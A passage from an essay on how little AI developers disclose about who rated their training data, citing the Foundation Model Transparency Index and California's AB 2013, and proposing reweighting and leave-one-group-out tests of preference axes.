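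The leading laboratories publish much less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The early papers are fairly informative. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported about 40 contractors, of whom 53% were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the US, and three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's early raters were all in the US; 68% were white, and most had a degree.

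Later documents rarely say who the raters were or how developers chose the prompts. For Llama 2, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons but not the number of raters or their demographics. Chalkidis suggests that developers disclose less partly out of secrecy, but also because they increasingly use AI feedback and write more about new capabilities. If AI models now make many of the choices, a list of raters would no longer be enough to show whom the data represent.

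*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

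OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. IBM earned all 34, so a company that wants to disclose this information can. But even a full score would not show whom a dataset represents, because the indicators cover where data workers are and what instructions they received, but not their ages, their politics or how they were recruited.

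California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to cover 12 categories of information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted documents in response. Neither named a specific dataset, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, and human-generated data appeared only as a general category. Outsiders still can't tell from these documents whose preferences shaped the models.

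### Checking an axis

A developer who has the data can test how much an axis depends on the sample, most simply by recomputing the axes with different group weights. In the example with the 2% minority, family overtakes detail once B makes up about 6% of the sample. Publishing that threshold would be more informative than publishing a single plot, especially if B's true size is uncertain.

Another test is to leave out one group of raters, or one source of prompts, and see whether the axes change direction or swap order. Removing any data will shift the axes slightly, so the developer should also remove the same number of raters or comparisons at random and compare the two changes. An axis that passes these tests may still mean different things in different countries, so the invariance tests are still needed.

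Readers can check for people or prompts that had no chance of entering the dataset only if the developer publishes the sampling frame, meaning the lists or services the raters and prompts came from. They also need to know how many people declined or dropped out, what instructions the raters received, and which comparisons the developer discarded.

Publishing detailed records about raters could reveal who they are, especially if they belong to small groups. Developers could release broad categories instead, or let outside researchers run the tests without seeing the records.
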